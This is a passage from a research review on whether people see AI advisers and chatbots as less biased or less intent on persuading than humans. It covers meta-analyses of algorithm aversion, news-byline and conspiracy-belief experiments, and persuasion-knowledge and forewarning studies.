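Feedback is also much scarcer outside the laboratory. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast, but the laptop shopper never does. If she finds an obvious mistake, such as a wrong price, she may well trust the chatbot less. If she doesn't, the initial preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found could last a long time.

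### Three large reviews

Researchers have compared people's responses to humans and machines hundreds of times. In 2025, three teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into overall estimates. In each, a positive d means that people favoured AI, and a negative d means that they favoured humans.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that people favour AI only when they think it is better than a human at the task and the task does not need to take account of the individual. They call this the capability–personalization framework. Across 163 studies, people favoured AI for tasks that met both conditions (d = 0.27) and humans for the rest (d = −0.50). At these effect sizes, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person responding to a human about 58 percent of the time for the first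 set of tasks and 36 percent for the second.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or working out when someone painted a picture. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even where it does as well as a human, because they want someone to consider their particular case. Personal treatment matters less for running an experiment with human participants, but people don't think AI is good enough at it.

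The capability half of the framework is close to common sense, since it would be strange if people preferred AI where they thought it was worse. The personalization half adds more, because it explains why people turn down a machine they consider superior. It also accounts for people's preferences better than the popular idea that they trust machines with logic but not with feelings. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that re-sorting the tasks by how analytical or how emotional they were did not reliably identify where people favour AI.

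One weakness is that the tasks were rated for capability and personalization by coders rather than by the experiments' participants, who can see a task differently. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal, while an applicant takes it very personally. Logg's dating task also fits the framework poorly. Predicting whether Julia will enjoy dinner with a particular man seems very personal, yet people still gave the algorithm more weight.

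The framework also leaves a lot of variation unexplained. For tasks that met both conditions, the supplement gives an 80 percent prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67, excluding outliers, which means the true effect in a new experiment should fall within that range four times out of five. So even under the most favourable conditions, a new experiment could find that people slightly prefer the human.

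*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. People responded most negatively to robots and less negatively to AI assistants and plain algorithms. They were more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion faded over time, especially in judgments of performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, published a summary under the same title. Its main lesson is that people trust AI "when it feels like a helpful assistant" and not when it seems awkwardly human.

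Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a smaller average of −0.15 across 287 results. They start from the idea that people can see AI as a tool and judge it by its usefulness, or see it as an agent and judge it more as they would a person. They coded features of each AI system and estimated how much each feature shifted d, holding the others constant. Presenting the AI as more capable than humans raised d by 0.48, the largest shift of any feature. Acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions instead of only advising, and 0.38 lower when it looked or talked like a human. Acceptance was 0.28 higher for general-purpose AI than for specialised AI, which fits the idea that people see it as a tool, since they tend to want a specialist when they consult a person.

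Li and colleagues inferred the two views from these features and did not ask participants which view they held. They call for a direct test. Some of the estimates also depend on few results, because only 18 of the 287 involved a human-like AI and only 37 a general-purpose one.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Participants | Main result (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 when AI seems more capable and personalization unnecessary, otherwise −0.50 |
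| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 on average, close to zero in recent years |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 on average, rising over time |

### Why the results differ

An average across experiments depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. Qin's figures are 0.27 for favourable tasks and −0.50 for the others. Using those figures, a collection with 55 percent unfavourable tasks would average about −0.15, which is Li's result, and one with 62 percent would average about −0.21, which is Zehnle's. This is only an illustration, because real meta-analyses don't weight every result equally, but it suggests that we can learn very little about people from the difference between −0.15 and −0.21. The results behind both averages also vary widely. Li's individual results run from −2.04 to 1.53, and the middle half from about −0.43 to 0.26.

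The teams also collected different kinds of response. Weight on advice measures only how people use a number they are given. The meta-analyses combine it with ratings of trust, feelings about a service and choices between a human and a machine. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues similarly found lower acceptance in behaviour, after controlling for other differences between studies.

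This helps explain why Logg's results are much more favourable to machines than the averages. Her algorithms had no body or personality and only gave advice. Most of her experiments also rewarded accuracy, and Li and colleagues found that d was 0.36 higher in studies with such incentives. People who want to win a bonus have good reason to set aside a dislike of machines and use the best estimate available.

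The disagreement about robots is harder to explain. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the worst response of all. The robots in the two sets of studies may have done different jobs. It would be unwise to draw conclusions about robots from either set until someone compares the two study by study.

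The change over time matters more for the present question. Li and colleagues estimate that d rises by 0.02 a year, so a gap of 0.15 would take seven or eight years to close. Zehnle's results suggest it has nearly closed already. AI has improved, people have become used to it, and researchers may have turned to tasks that suit it better. Any of these could explain the trend, and the meta-analyses can't fully separate them.

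They also contain little evidence about the assistants people use now. Qin and colleagues included articles only up to 2022, so their results largely predate ChatGPT. Only 7 of the results in Li's collection came from real-world settings. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, so laboratory studies may overstate people's aversion in ordinary use. Summarizing this evidence in a single number would be overconfident, but a general aversion to advice from today's chatbots looks unlikely.

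### Nobody had a stake in 163 pounds

Algorithm appreciation in these experiments is not good evidence that people see machines as disinterested, because the human advice was disinterested too. In Logg's photograph experiment, nobody stood to gain if participants guessed a stranger's weight too low or too high, so past participants had no reason to lie. The same is true of the song rankings and Julia's dinner.

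Birnbaum and Stegner's model, introduced earlier, shows why this matters. It separates the weight that a listener gives a source (w) from the correction she makes for its lean (b). Applied to a person revising an estimate, it gives

final estimate = first estimate + w × (advice + b − first estimate)

Suppose the shopper thinks a laptop is worth $700 and an advisor values it at $900. If w is 0.45 and she suspects no bias, she moves to $790, and her measured weight on advice is 0.45. If w is the same but she first subtracts $100 from the advisor's figure for a suspected commission, she moves to $745, and her measured weight on advice falls to 0.225. She would also end at $745 if she suspected no bias but gave the advisor half the weight, so we can't tell from her final estimate alone which of these happened.

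In the photograph experiment, b was presumably close to zero under both labels. If so, the difference between 0.45 and 0.30 must come almost entirely from w, which reflects how much participants thought the source knew. People's descriptions of algorithms fit this. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm", and most described a calculation, a step-by-step procedure or a formula. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants compare the model with a human on up to eight attributes, such as avoiding obvious mistakes and learning from experience, but none of the eight concerned honesty or interests.

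The meta-analyses don't examine whether the AI's owner would profit from the user's decision. Li and colleagues coded nine features of the AI and four of the task, including cost, privacy and moral relevance, but not this. Qin's framework concerns capability and personal treatment. The trend that Zehnle and colleagues found is clearest for judgments of competence, so people may now think machines are more capable without having changed their views about whose interests the machines serve.

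Logg and colleagues end their paper by warning that people who rely willingly on algorithms may be vulnerable to manipulation. This worry is reasonable, but none of their experiments included anyone with a reason to manipulate. To test it, researchers would have to present both the human's and the algorithm's advice as coming from a source with a motive. For instance, they could tell participants that the estimate came from a diet company that profits when people guess too high. If participants corrected for the company's interest when its employee made the estimate, but not when its algorithm did, they would be treating the machine as neutral.

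## Whether people see AI sources as less biased and less intent on persuading

The advice-taking experiments reveal little about whether people think machines have motives, but other experiments measure this more directly. Researchers show people a news story, a correction or an argument on a disputed subject, tell them it came from a person or a machine, and ask them to rate how biased the source is. In a few experiments, people also rate how hard the source was trying to persuade them. The bias ratings test the first step of the claim, and the ratings of persuasive intent test the second.

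### Machine bylines in the news

Software now writes many routine news stories about sport, weather and finance, and researchers have often tested how readers respond when the byline names a machine. Some results fit the machine heuristic. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) describes an experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) with a story about abortion. A machine byline reduced hostile media perception, the impression common among partisans that coverage is slanted against their own side, because readers saw the source as less biased. In Liu and Wei (2019), which used stories on subjects such as refugees and universal healthcare, readers thought the machine more objective but the human writer more expert. This is useful evidence for the first step, because greater perceived expertise can't explain why the machine seemed more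 objective.

Other results show the opposite effect or none. A 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no difference in credibility between human and automated news. Even Sundar and Nass's experiment on computer-selected stories found no credibility advantage for the computer.

Waddell suspected the topic might explain the disagreement, since a weather report leaves little room for bias. In July 2023 he gave 820 Americans a story about the weather or the stock market, with the byline "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". Some stories only reported figures, while the rest added a contested interpretation, either that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had lifted the market.

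Readers rated the story's bias at 3.11 out of 7 under the machine byline and 3.22 under the human one. The difference of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.33. Even the top of that range is a Cohen's d of only 0.18, so if a machine byline makes stories like these seem less biased, the effect is very small. The contested interpretations did not change this pattern. Readers also rated the story slightly more trustworthy under the human byline (4.96 against 4.69).

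Many readers didn't notice the byline. When the instructions didn't mention the author, at most 53 percent could say afterwards whether a human or an algorithm had written the story. Almost everyone remembered when the instructions identified the author beforehand, and only these readers rated the human as more trustworthy than the algorithm.

Waddell also measured the machine heuristic in almost the words Sundar had used, asking people whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and must be free of bias. Average agreement was 2.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral. A person could think algorithms are usually less biased than journalists and still reject the word "must". The result still counts somewhat against the theory, because people on average disagreed with its central rule when asked about it directly.

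Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, studied a more divisive subject. They recruited 477 people to read an article for or against gender-neutral language in German, credited to either a journalist or a news algorithm. They measured how accurate, authentic and believable the article seemed, but did not ask directly about bias. They expected readers to resist an unwelcome article less if it was credited to the algorithm, but the results again went against expectations.

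Attributing an article to an algorithm made no detectable difference to how much readers trusted it when they disagreed with it, but lowered their trust when they agreed with it. The gap in trust narrowed, as the researchers had hoped, but only because of that drop. Readers who disagreed with an article may have had little suspicion for the machine byline to remove, since they found it about as trustworthy as readers with no opinion on the subject did.

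As in the airline-booking experiment, the result depended on people's prior beliefs about machines. Readers who thought machines were objective and accurate trusted the article more when it was credited to the algorithm, while other readers tended to prefer the journalist. The average across both groups showed no difference.

### Fact-checkers and loan assessors

Being corrected gives people a reason to question the source. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* cites experiments in which partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when the label credited an AI instead of a person. In another experiment it cites, corrections about COVID-19 provoked less motivated reasoning when they came from an AI than when they came from human experts.

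The Republican result may reflect attitudes toward human fact-checkers as much as attitudes toward machines. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) note in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* that Republican presidential candidates accused fact-checkers of bias in 2012 and 2016, and that Republicans have a lower opinion of the mainstream media than Democrats do. Readers who have learned to distrust human fact-checkers could prefer almost any alternative.

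Amaddio and colleagues' experiments show that people don't necessarily see an automated fact-checker as neutral. The researchers told participants that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low, then had an automated system correct the claim. In the first experiment, with 302 people, expectations of the system's accuracy varied widely, and participants' views on gun control predicted how they judged the system after the correction. In the second, the researchers described the system as either 67 or 97 percent accurate, and participants' prior views mattered less when the figure was 97. The experiments had no human fact-checker for comparison, so they can't show whether people gave the system more benefit of the doubt than they would have given a person.

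The researchers told everyone in the first experiment that a non-partisan group had funded the system, so that fewer people would suspect its developers of having a vested interest. They evidently thought that some participants would consider the motives of the people who made the system. An experiment could test how many people do this by leaving out the reassurance for half the participants.

A machine label can also make a judgment seem less fair. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed people assessments of whether loan applicants would repay, attributing the same assessments to either a statistical model or a human analyst. Participants rated the assessments as less fair when they were attributed to the model. In some conditions the assessments were biased against women, and participants judged the biased human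 about as favourably as the unbiased model.

This contradicts the idea that people always see machines as fairer. But like the negative machine heuristic, it doesn't require people to suspect the machine's motives. A participant might call a model unfair because it seems to ignore an applicant's circumstances, yet be certain it had nothing to gain from refusing the loan.

### Opposing arguments credited to ChatGPT

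The most direct evidence for the second step comes from four experiments with over 2,000 participants in total. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people a message that argued against their own position on a policy. Within each experiment, people who held the same view read the same message, and only the stated source varied. Participants then rated how biased and how informative the source was, along with its persuasive intent (for example, how motivated it was to persuade them).

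The first two experiments concerned universal healthcare. In one, the alternative to ChatGPT was another participant, and in the other it was an expert on the subject.

| Average rating | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Persuasive intent | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

All six differences favour ChatGPT, and none is likely to be due to chance. People even considered ChatGPT more informative than the expert. This is good evidence that people can see an AI source as less biased and less intent on persuading than a human one when the message contradicts what they believe.

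They still saw ChatGPT as having some persuasive intent, since a score of 5.26 is well above the bottom of any rating scale that starts at 0 or 1. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Tormala explained the idea behind the experiments by saying that people believe AI "has no persuasive intent", but the ratings support only the weaker claim that people think it has somewhat less than an expert. In the notation used earlier, readers seem to assume a lower β for ChatGPT than for an expert, but not a β of zero. This is unsurprising, because the message argued for one side, and readers can see that regardless of who wrote it.

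The size of ChatGPT's advantage also depended almost entirely on which human it was compared with. The gap in persuasive intent was 0.42 against a fellow participant and 1.28 against an expert. ChatGPT's own score hardly changed, from 5.17 to 5.26, while the human score rose by almost a whole point. The gap in bias grew for the same reason. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that readers' view of ChatGPT was fairly stable while their views of people varied much more. An expert who argues against you on healthcare has presumably taken a side and may have a reputation to defend.

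The other two experiments used human sources with a more obvious agenda. One credited a message about vaccination to either Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, or a social media influencer. The other credited a message about gun control to either PaLM 2, a Google language model, or an advocacy group. People again saw Bard as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading than the influencer. In both experiments, they were more receptive to the message and more willing to share it when it was credited to an AI. In the gun-control experiment, they also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side of the issue when the message was credited to PaLM 2, rating them 40.5 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.0 when it was credited to the advocacy group.

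Comparing AI with influencers and advocacy groups makes sense in one respect, since the claim is that assistants escape the suspicion people have of advertisers and advocates. But the two labels differ in more than whether the source is a machine. An advocacy group exists to persuade people, while the label "PaLM 2" doesn't name anyone with an interest in gun control. Readers can reasonably infer from the labels that the group is more intent on persuading them. To isolate the effect of the source being a machine, researchers could adapt the diet-company test suggested earlier and compare the advocacy group's spokesperson with its chatbot.

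It is also hard to tell which of the three beliefs made people more receptive, because only the label varied. Lu and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis of the vaccination experiment that all three contributed, but people who find a message reasonable for some other reason may rate its source higher on all three. People can also be receptive to an opposing argument, reading it calmly and passing it on to a friend, without being persuaded by it. The researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

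### A chatbot that seemed less neutral than a person

The most serious contrary evidence appeared in August 2026, in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Paul Ballot of Radboud University in the Netherlands and three colleagues recruited British and American adults who viewed COVID-19 vaccines negatively and believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it over three rounds with a chatbot instructed to reduce their belief. A control group chatted about the fire service instead.

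The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human partners believable, they gave them a backstory, delayed their replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. The same language model, with the same instructions, wrote the replies under every label.

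They expected confidence in the theory to fall more with the AI label, partly because AI would seem more neutral, but it fell less. The drop was about 7 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person, a difference of 5.9 points (95% CI 2.6 to 9.2). Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the person (d = −0.52) on questions such as whether its position came from an objective analysis.

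The researchers asked whether the partner had tried to force its opinion on the participant or make a decision for them, which is close to a measure of persuasive intent. Participants agreed more that it had when they thought the partner was an AI (d = 0.26). So they did not see the AI as especially objective, and they apparently felt more pressure from it than from a person who said the same kinds of things.

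Exclusions may have biased the result. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human. That was roughly a third of those who completed the human-label conversation, and about 182 remained. The AI-label group was not deceived about its partner, so its most suspicious members stayed in. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, the human label will look more effective than it was.

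If the 87 excluded participants had been counted and none had changed their minds, the average fall in the human-label group would have been roughly 9 points instead of 13. That is still a little more than the AI's 7, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The neutrality result is less sensitive to the exclusions. The human partner scored about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale, and to cancel that out, the 87 would have had to rate their partner about 1.4 points lower than the AI group rated theirs. People who had just caught a chatbot posing as a social worker might be that harsh, but only if they felt strongly about it. The researchers found that excluded and retained participants differed in gender but not in age, education or initial belief, and adjusting for gender did not remove the effect of the label. None of these checks measures how suspicious someone is.

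A separate problem is that participants answered the questions about machines after the conversation. Within the AI group, people with a stronger belief in the machine heuristic saw the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). This fits the theory, but the conversation may also have shaped their answers. One question was whether they trusted AI more than humans when discussing their beliefs, and people might well have said yes because the chatbot had just persuaded them or no because it had just annoyed them.

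*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a similarly ambiguous result from live online debates. People who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who thought they had debated a human. But they guessed after the debate, so some may have changed their minds first and then decided their opponent was an AI because they found it easier to concede to a machine.

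Random assignment protects the comparison between the labels from this problem, but not the correlations within the AI group. Even so, participants rated neutrality after their partner had contradicted them three times, whereas the machine heuristic is about first impressions. They could have assumed at first that the AI was impartial and dropped that assumption once it started to argue, and ratings taken only at the end would not show the change.

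### An experiment that found no difference

The conspiracy experiment closely followed an earlier one reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier experiment, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with OpenAI's GPT-4o over two rounds. The researchers introduced the model as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels.

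This result is evidence that any effect of the label is small. With 955 people divided between two labels and a p-value above 0.25, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The human label's advantage in the COVID experiment was 0.30. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one model than under another. This one should not be read as the odds against an effect of the label, because the alternative model also included the chatbot's writing style and every combination of label, style and type of belief, and the Bayes factor penalised it for all of these together.

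The word "expert" only implied a human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Such suspicion would weaken any effect of the label, although excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people also dropped out under the expert label (47.5 percent compared with 42.7 percent).

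Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuaded people with facts and evidence, not by seeming impartial. Their result shows that people didn't need to think they were talking to a machine to be persuaded. It can't show what they thought about the machine's motives, since an AI label might make a source seem both more impartial and less understanding, and these effects could cancel out. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* likewise found no significant difference between AI and human labels on policy messages, which leaves the same question open.

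### Comparator, topic, date and format

The conflict over perceived bias probably arises mostly from which humans the AI was compared with. Lu's human sources included an influencer and an advocacy group, which people expect to have an agenda. The COVID experiment used a student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, who had no obvious stake in the theory and seemed to be practising how to talk to people. The paper acknowledges that these roles may have seemed unusually neutral. If so, the human label would have reduced perceived bias, and the AI label need not have increased it. People could easily see an AI as more biased than a trainee social worker but less biased than an advocacy group. They would then have no general view on whether machines are less biased than humans, and the laptop shopper might suspect the chatbot less than the salesperson but more than her friend.

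Lu's comparison of ChatGPT with a fellow participant doesn't fit this explanation neatly. The participant had no visible stake either, and people still saw ChatGPT as less biased. But that comparison produced the smallest gaps in perceived bias and intent to persuade, and readers may have taken the participant's message as a stranger's personal opinion, whereas a trainee would seem to be doing a job.

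The results more likely differ because of who took part than because of the topic. Lu and colleagues' messages opposed whatever view the reader held, so people on both sides of each issue read them. Everyone in the COVID experiment already distrusted the vaccine and suspected a plot by powerful people. To them, a chatbot from a large technology company may seem like another official source, although nobody has tested this. The COVID researchers suggest instead that people are warier of AI on health topics because the stakes are personal, but Lu and colleagues found the reverse with messages about universal healthcare and vaccination.

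Attitudes may also have soured over time. Google retired the name Bard in February 2024, so Lu's vaccination experiment probably dates from before then. The COVID experiment used a model released in 2025, and the paper lists disappointing experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage as possible reasons for the change. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment that deliberately damaged AI's reputation for neutrality. But Waddell's readers were already rejecting the machine heuristic in July 2023, so disillusionment since then can't be the full explanation. Isolating the effect of time would require asking new groups of people the same questions about the same sources each year.

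The remaining difference is that Lu's participants read a single message supposedly produced by a machine, while those in the COVID experiment had a conversation. Their partner answered each person's own reasons and kept pressing, which makes the aim of changing their mind obvious. The researchers also rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound human under both labels, which made them less polite. People who expected a courteous machine may have been put off by a blunt one. However, Boissin and colleagues also used conversations, varied the chatbot's style separately from the label, and found that neither style nor label mattered. Format might therefore help explain why the COVID result differs from Lu's, but not why it differs from that of Boissin and colleagues.

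In all three projects, the source contradicted something people already believed. A shopper who asks an assistant which laptop to buy starts the conversation herself, wants an answer and often has no firm opinion to contradict. She has fewer signs of persuasion to notice than Lu's readers, who rated ChatGPT above 5 for persuasive intent after reading a one-sided argument. She would probably rate her assistant's persuasive intent lower, even if a laptop maker had paid for the recommendation.

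## How recognising a persuasion attempt produces resistance

Seeing little persuasive intent in her assistant is a problem for the laptop shopper only if seeing more would have made her more careful, as the third step of the claim assumes. Researchers have studied this question since the 1960s, almost always with human persuaders such as salespeople, speakers and advertisers. They have found that people resist more when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but the effect is often small and depends on more than noticing the motive.

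### The persuasion knowledge model

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. In the model, an "agent" tries to persuade a "target", who draws on several kinds of knowledge. For someone shopping for a laptop, topic knowledge is what she knows about laptops, agent knowledge is what she knows about the salesperson and the shop, and persuasion knowledge is what she knows about persuasion in general. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. The model extends Wright's earlier idea of the "schemer schema".

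Suppose a salesperson tells a shopper that only two laptops are left at this price. At first she takes this as information about stock. Then she remembers that shops often say such things to hurry people, and she takes the remark as information more about the salesperson than about the laptop. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to advertising that looks like ordinary entertainment. Viewers who realise that it is meant to persuade them may also feel deceived.

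The shopper's coping response is whatever she does next. She might ask to see the stockroom, ignore everything else the salesperson says, or leave. She might buy the laptop anyway, because she had already chosen it and wants to get home. Coping is broader than resisting because she has goals of her own. Recognising a tactic can even increase trust. A money-back guarantee is plainly meant to sell laptops, but it would cost the shop money if the laptops were bad.

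The model also implies that people can reject a bad recommendation without suspecting anyone. If the shopper knows that the processor is five years old, she can reject the recommendation without knowing about the commission. Persuasion knowledge matters most when people have little topic knowledge, which is also when they are most likely to ask for advice.

### When an ulterior motive comes to mind

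Knowing that salespeople flatter customers helps a customer only if they think of it at the time. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that before people use their persuasion knowledge to judge a salesperson, they have to infer that a motive to persuade may lie behind the salesperson's behaviour. Whether they make this inference depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare.

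*Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* gives the example of a car salesperson who says a colour brings out the customer's eyes. The customer might take this as a sales tactic or a kind remark. She is more likely to suspect a tactic if she is about to choose a car than if she has already paid, because before the sale the salesperson has an obvious reason to please her.

Campbell and Kirmani compared targets, who were busy dealing with the salesperson, with observers, who only had to watch. When the salesperson's ulterior motive came easily to mind, both groups used their persuasion knowledge. When the motive was less obvious, the targets used that knowledge less than the observers did and judged the salesperson more sincere.

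Someone taking advice in a conversation is in the position of the busy target. A shopper who is explaining her needs to a chatbot and comparing processors has little attention left to wonder who pays for the service, and nothing on the screen may remind her. She might not suspect a motive even if she has never thought of machines as objective. Distraction is a simpler explanation for low suspicion of AI sources than the machine heuristic, and experiments that find low suspicion don't always rule it out.

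### Warning people in advance

In forewarning experiments, researchers tell participants what is coming, so participants don't have to notice it themselves. Some experiments use a warning of intent, which is a statement that a message is designed to change people's minds. Others use a warning of topic and position. For example, participants might hear that a speaker will argue for higher bus fares, without any mention of an aim to persuade. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined the results of both kinds of experiment. All the messages argued against what the participants already believed.

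In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, people who had received a warning were less persuaded than people who had not (d = −0.42, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.22). Sixteen of the 17 results were in this direction. But in seven studies that allowed the comparison, people who received both the warning and the message still tended to agree with the message more than people who received neither (d = 0.21).

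If resistance depends on recognising a motive, warnings of intent should work better than warnings of topic and position. They did not.

| What the warning mentioned | Studies | Effect on agreement (d) | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to persuade only | 5 | −0.45 | −0.64 to −0.26 |
| Topic and position only | 7 | −0.42 | −0.58 to −0.26 |
| Intent, topic and position | 3 | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |

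This comparison is rough because different researchers ran the studies on different topics. Going by the confidence intervals, either of the first two kinds of warning could be more effective than the other by about 0.25. People who hear that a speaker will argue for higher fares can also guess that he wants to persuade them. Still, the results suggest that people can resist a message because it threatens their opinion, whatever they think of the speaker's motives. The people who argued with a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines may have resisted for the same reason.

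How much the topic mattered to people made a far bigger difference. In six experiments that varied the topic's importance, warnings had a large effect when it was important to participants (d = −0.92) and none when it wasn't (d = −0.01). In several of these experiments, researchers told students about a proposed university policy, such as a compulsory final exam, that would begin either soon or years later. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, the warning had an effect of −1.32 among students who expected the policy to affect them and −0.17 among the others. The first group had only 41 students, so the size of that effect is uncertain, but the pattern fits the other studies. A warning about a sponsored recommendation might therefore protect someone buying a laptop but not someone buying a phone case.

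Warnings can also backfire before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at that point, warned people had already moved towards the position they expected to hear (d = 0.43). The shift was larger when they expected an expert, and it disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to give in would rather agree early than look gullible later. After people heard the message, warnings usually produced resistance.

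### Reactance and counterarguing

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a warning makes people resist. The first is reactance, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to decide want to restore it, and rejecting the message is an easy way to do so because they don't have to think about what it says. A teenager who was about to put on a coat may leave it at home because a parent told him to wear it.

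The second, counterarguing, takes more work because the listener needs time, attention and some knowledge of the subject. A shopper who hears that a laptop's battery lasts 20 hours might ask whether anyone measured this with the screen at full brightness.

Wood and Quinn's results favour counterarguing over annoyance as the explanation for resistance. In three studies, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning no longer produced resistance (d = 0.20, 95% CI −0.11 to 0.50). Distraction should matter less if people were simply annoyed. In three other studies, participants wrote down their thoughts before the message, and resistance was somewhat stronger than usual (d = −0.64). In two of these, published by Petty and Cacioppo in 1977, participants ended up further from the speaker's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the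 message.

A delay between the warning and the message also increased resistance, but apparently only when people cared about the topic. In three experiments on topics that mattered to participants, such as limits on teenage driving, a delay of two to ten minutes increased resistance by 0.34. Presumably people who didn't care about the topic didn't spend the delay thinking about it.

Reactance may still play a part. Wood and Quinn mention a 1986 experiment in which people warned of persuasive intent were more worried about manipulation, at least before the message. This worry might motivate people to counterargue, and the counterarguing might then produce the resistance. Few of the studies measured what participants felt, so Wood and Quinn had to infer motives from changes in attitude.

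### What sponsorship labels do

Outside the laboratory, warnings are often labels on sponsored content, such as "This program contains product placement" on television or "#spon" on a social media post. Eisend and colleagues combined 473 results from 57 data sets that compared content with and without such labels. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The table adds the approximate Cohen's d for each, assuming groups of equal size.

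| Effect of a sponsorship label on | Correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy, and similar intentions | −0.023 | −0.05 |

Labels help people recognise persuasion, make them a little more resistant to it and slightly lower their opinion of the brand. These effects are statistically significant, but the effect on what people intend to buy is not. This is a serious limit, because sponsors care more about sales than about a slightly lower opinion of the brand.

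Eisend and colleagues also separated recognising an advertisement from understanding that it is meant to persuade. In their statistical model, people who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better but did not like it any less. People who understood the persuasive intent liked the brand less, and their memory was no better or worse. The model is correlational, so other differences between people could explain part of these results. But the distinction matters for the third step, since a person can know that something is an advertisement without thinking about what the advertiser wants.

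The model also helps explain why labels have such small effects on attitudes. Labels correlate at 0.257 with understanding the intent, and understanding has an estimated effect of −0.326 on attitude to the brand. Multiplying the two gives about −0.08, most of the total effect of −0.108. Much of the effect is lost at the first stage because many people who see the label still don't think about the intent.

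Labels that mentioned the aim of persuading people had a stronger correlation with understanding (0.449) than labels that didn't (0.203), although only six results involved such wording. Labels containing the word "advertising" were better than those without it at helping people recognise advertising. Experiments with chatbots have since made a similar comparison between telling users what the source is and telling them its aim.

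The evidence on timing is less consistent. In a television experiment, Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens found that a label shown before or during the sponsored content gave viewers time to recognise it and think about it critically. But across the studies Eisend and colleagues combined, labels shown afterwards did more damage to the brand (a correlation of −0.348, compared with −0.048 for other labels) and to credibility. People may correct their opinion more firmly when they have just formed it, or they may resent having been fooled. Either way, this is some of the best evidence in this literature for the third step, because people who had already seen the content without a warning judged it more harshly when they learned about the motive.

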